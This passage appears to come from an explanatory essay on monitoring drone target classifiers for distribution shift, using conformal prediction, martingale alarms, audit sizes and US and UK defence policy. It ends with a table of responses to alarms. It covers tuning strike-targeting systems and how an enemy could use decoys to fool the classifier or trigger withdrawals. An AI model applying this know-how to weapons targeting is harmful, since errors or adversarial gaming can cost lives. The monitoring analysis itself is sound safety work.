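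### Ignoring changes that do no harm

An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm when coverage has not fallen. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated a change in medical-spending data that made prediction easier, and the martingale raised an alarm even though coverage rose. They instead compute the p-values with likelihood-ratio weights, which keeps the bet fair as long as only the mix of inputs has changed and the estimated weights are right.

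WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which needs no labels. When this martingale detects a new mix of inputs, WATCH starts weighting. If the weighted martingale later raises an alarm too, this suggests that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it does with decoys.

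In a test on small photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when just under half of the images were slightly too bright. It raised one when 70% of them had the strongest brightness corruption. The ordinary martingale had already reacted to the mild change.

The first four versions of the paper by Prinster and colleagues left out the assumption that each new data point may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. They now give a counterexample with three observations to show why it is needed. They say their covariate-shift test meets this condition automatically, so their experiments remain valid. Successive observations of one convoy don't meet it, because the next vehicle resembles the last one more than those seen an hour ago.

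### Tracking the misses themselves

A commander may care only about a rise in the miss rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that tracks a deployed model's errors and raises an alarm when the error rate has clearly passed a tolerated level. The monitor uses labelled looks, since checking for an error means checking whether the list contained the true label.

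To test whether the miss rate has risen from 10% to 23%, the gambler multiplies the stake by 0.23 / 0.10 = 2.3 after a miss and by 0.77 / 0.90 = 0.856 after a hit. The average factor is 1 at a miss rate of 10% and less than 1 at lower rates, so the same limit of 1/c on false alarms applies. The table shows roughly how many labelled looks the gambler needs to reach 100 euros when the bet matches the true miss rate.

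| True coverage | Labelled looks before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 77% | 65 |
| 85% | 380 |
| 88% | 2,200 |

A real monitor would be slower because nobody knows the new miss rate beforehand. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) likewise find that their method detects harmful changes sooner when a model's average loss rises more.

Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 labelled points on average to detect the change, while the Podkopaev–Ramdas test needed 537 to 803. Exact scores carry more information than hits and misses, which probably explains part of the difference.

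Much of this advantage disappeared under a looser rule that allows one false alarm per 20,000 points on average. The martingale then needed 102 to 156 points, while a version of the Podkopaev–Ramdas method that checks after every point needed 111 to 193.

These delays are all measured in labels. If one look in 1,000 gets a label and the drone takes one look per second, 116 to 190 labels require 32 to 53 hours of flying, plus the time each label takes to arrive. Auditing a random 1% of looks would cut the flying time to between three and five hours. The alarm may never go off if the labels come mainly from successful strikes.

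### A failing network behind good coverage

An online method that keeps adapting can prevent a coverage monitor from detecting that the network is getting worse. In the snow, ACI brings coverage back to 90% by lengthening the lists, so the miss rate looks normal.

Kasa and colleagues tested label-free conformal prediction on a network classifying photographs whose corruption gradually became severe. Over the whole sequence, a fixed threshold covered the true label for only 59% of images. Four online methods that received every true label kept coverage at 90%, but their lists averaged between 101 and 417 of the 1,000 labels, and at least 455 in the worst stretch of 128 images. The label-free method with adaptation covered 88% with lists averaging 22 labels, though its coverage was 20 points off target in its worst stretch.

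Argüello Ron and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. On real photographs of the disaster arena, ACI's lists contained the correct output 90.7% of the time and averaged 3.5 of the network's five outputs. The network's single best guess was wrong 42% of the time.

The failure of their second model, which outlines objects in an image, was even easier to overlook. Of the pixels it labelled that could be scored, 98.5% were correct on the real photographs, compared with 54% in simulation. But it labelled only 1% of all pixels in the photographs, down from 6% in simulation. A monitor that checks only the pixels a model labels would have recorded a large improvement.

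A team can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the original threshold and, whenever a true label arrives, checking whether the list from that threshold would have contained it. In the snow, the adapted lists cover 90% and the frozen ones 77%, so adaptation masks a 13-point loss of coverage. A martingale that compares new scores with the original archive also avoids the problem, because the scores don't depend on the current list length, as long as nobody replaces the archive or retrains the network. The team should also record the average list length, the share of full lists and the number of objects that the detector finds.

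### How many looks an audit needs

An audit measures coverage directly by labelling a random sample of looks. If n looks are drawn independently and labelled correctly, and the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). With 900 looks, this is 1 percentage point, so the measured coverage will fall within about 2 points of the true value in 95% of such audits.

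| Audited looks | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 900 | 2.0 points |
| 3,600 | 1.0 point |

At 15 minutes per look, 900 looks take 225 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts. Even then, the audit gives only a rough estimate for rare classes. If 5% of looks show ambulances, the audit contains about 45 of them, and the margin for them is nearly 9 points. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take 900 ambulances, and therefore about 18,000 random looks.

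Dependence between looks raises these numbers. Suppose the 900 looks are ten frames each of 90 vehicles, and that hits and misses on the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The 900 looks are then equivalent to about 164 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.6 points. Adding vehicles narrows the margin far more than adding frames of the same vehicles.

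The robot study suggests that the correction can be even larger. Argüello Ron and colleagues had more than 11,000 terrain patches from the real arena, but they came from only 72 photographs. When they allowed for this, their margins became about three times as wide. Getting the old margin back would take roughly nine times as many patches. At that ratio, a 900-look audit would need about 8,100 looks.

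An audit also measures past coverage. If snow fell for the last third of the period, 900 looks would show coverage of about 86%, a third of the way from the old level to the current 77%. The team needs the date of each look to see the full drop.

### What official policy asks for

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems mainly requires new testing when something changes. In the January 2023 version, changes made after initial operational testing require further tests to show that critical safety features still work. An approved autonomous weapon may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what was originally approved. Snow, a new theatre and plywood turrets could all count as such differences, but somebody has to notice them before a review can begin.

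The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. DoDM 5000.101, a manual from December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and treats evaluation as continuing throughout a system's life. The British counterpart, JSP 936 on dependable AI in defence (November 2024), also covers systems in service.

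None of the three sets a minimum coverage rate, an audit size or a maximum acceptable delay before an alarm, so each programme has to choose its own. The rule on changes also affects the choice of method. ACI adjusts a single number within known limits, so a team can test the full range beforehand. A network that adapts to every batch of images changes slightly each time, and it is hard to see how anyone would retest it in the field.

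### After an alarm

The right response depends on what has changed. With a monitor like WATCH, a team could start from the following table.

| Alarm on inputs | Alarm on labelled scores | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A new mix of familiar images | Keep the weights and watch the list length |
| Yes | Yes | Conditions too new for the weights | Longer lists, referral, new labels |
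| No | Yes | Decoys or another change in what images mean | Referral or withdrawal |
| No | No | No change, or too few labels to detect one | Continue the audits |

Lengthening the lists is the quickest response, since the team only has to lower the softmax cut-off. This helps when the network still ranks the true label fairly high, as with tanks in snow. With a good decoy, the true label "truck" may rank last, and then only a list of every label contains it.

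The team can refer looks to a human analyst when there are few of them. If a drone takes one look per second and an analyst needs a minute for each, referring every look would occupy 60 analysts. The team could refer only the looks that may lead to a strike, or follow Argüello Ron and colleagues, who suggest referring every list with more than one label. The second rule would not refer the decoy, because its list, {tank}, has only one label. The analyst also needs better evidence than the image that misled the network, such as a second viewing angle or a thermal image.

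Returning to an earlier threshold makes sense when the update was a mistake, for example because false reports of misses made the lists too long or selected labels made them too short. The team then also has to restore the network that the old threshold was set for. If the weather or the enemy has changed, going back brings back the problem the update was meant to fix.

The remaining option is withdrawal, which can be partial. The drone could stop classifying tank-shaped objects and go on sorting the rest. An enemy who learns what triggers a withdrawal may try to cause one, for instance by parking a few strange vehicles where the drone will see them. This is a reason to count each vehicle once, instead of once per frame, and to require more evidence for more drastic steps. A team might lengthen the lists when the gambler's fortune reaches 20 euros, refer all strike decisions at 100 and withdraw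 the function at 1,000. The chances of ever taking these steps by mistake are then at most 5%, 1% and 0.1% for each monitor.

A withdrawn classifier can keep running with its lists hidden from users. The team can then compare those lists with labels from an audit and return the classifier to use once coverage has recovered.
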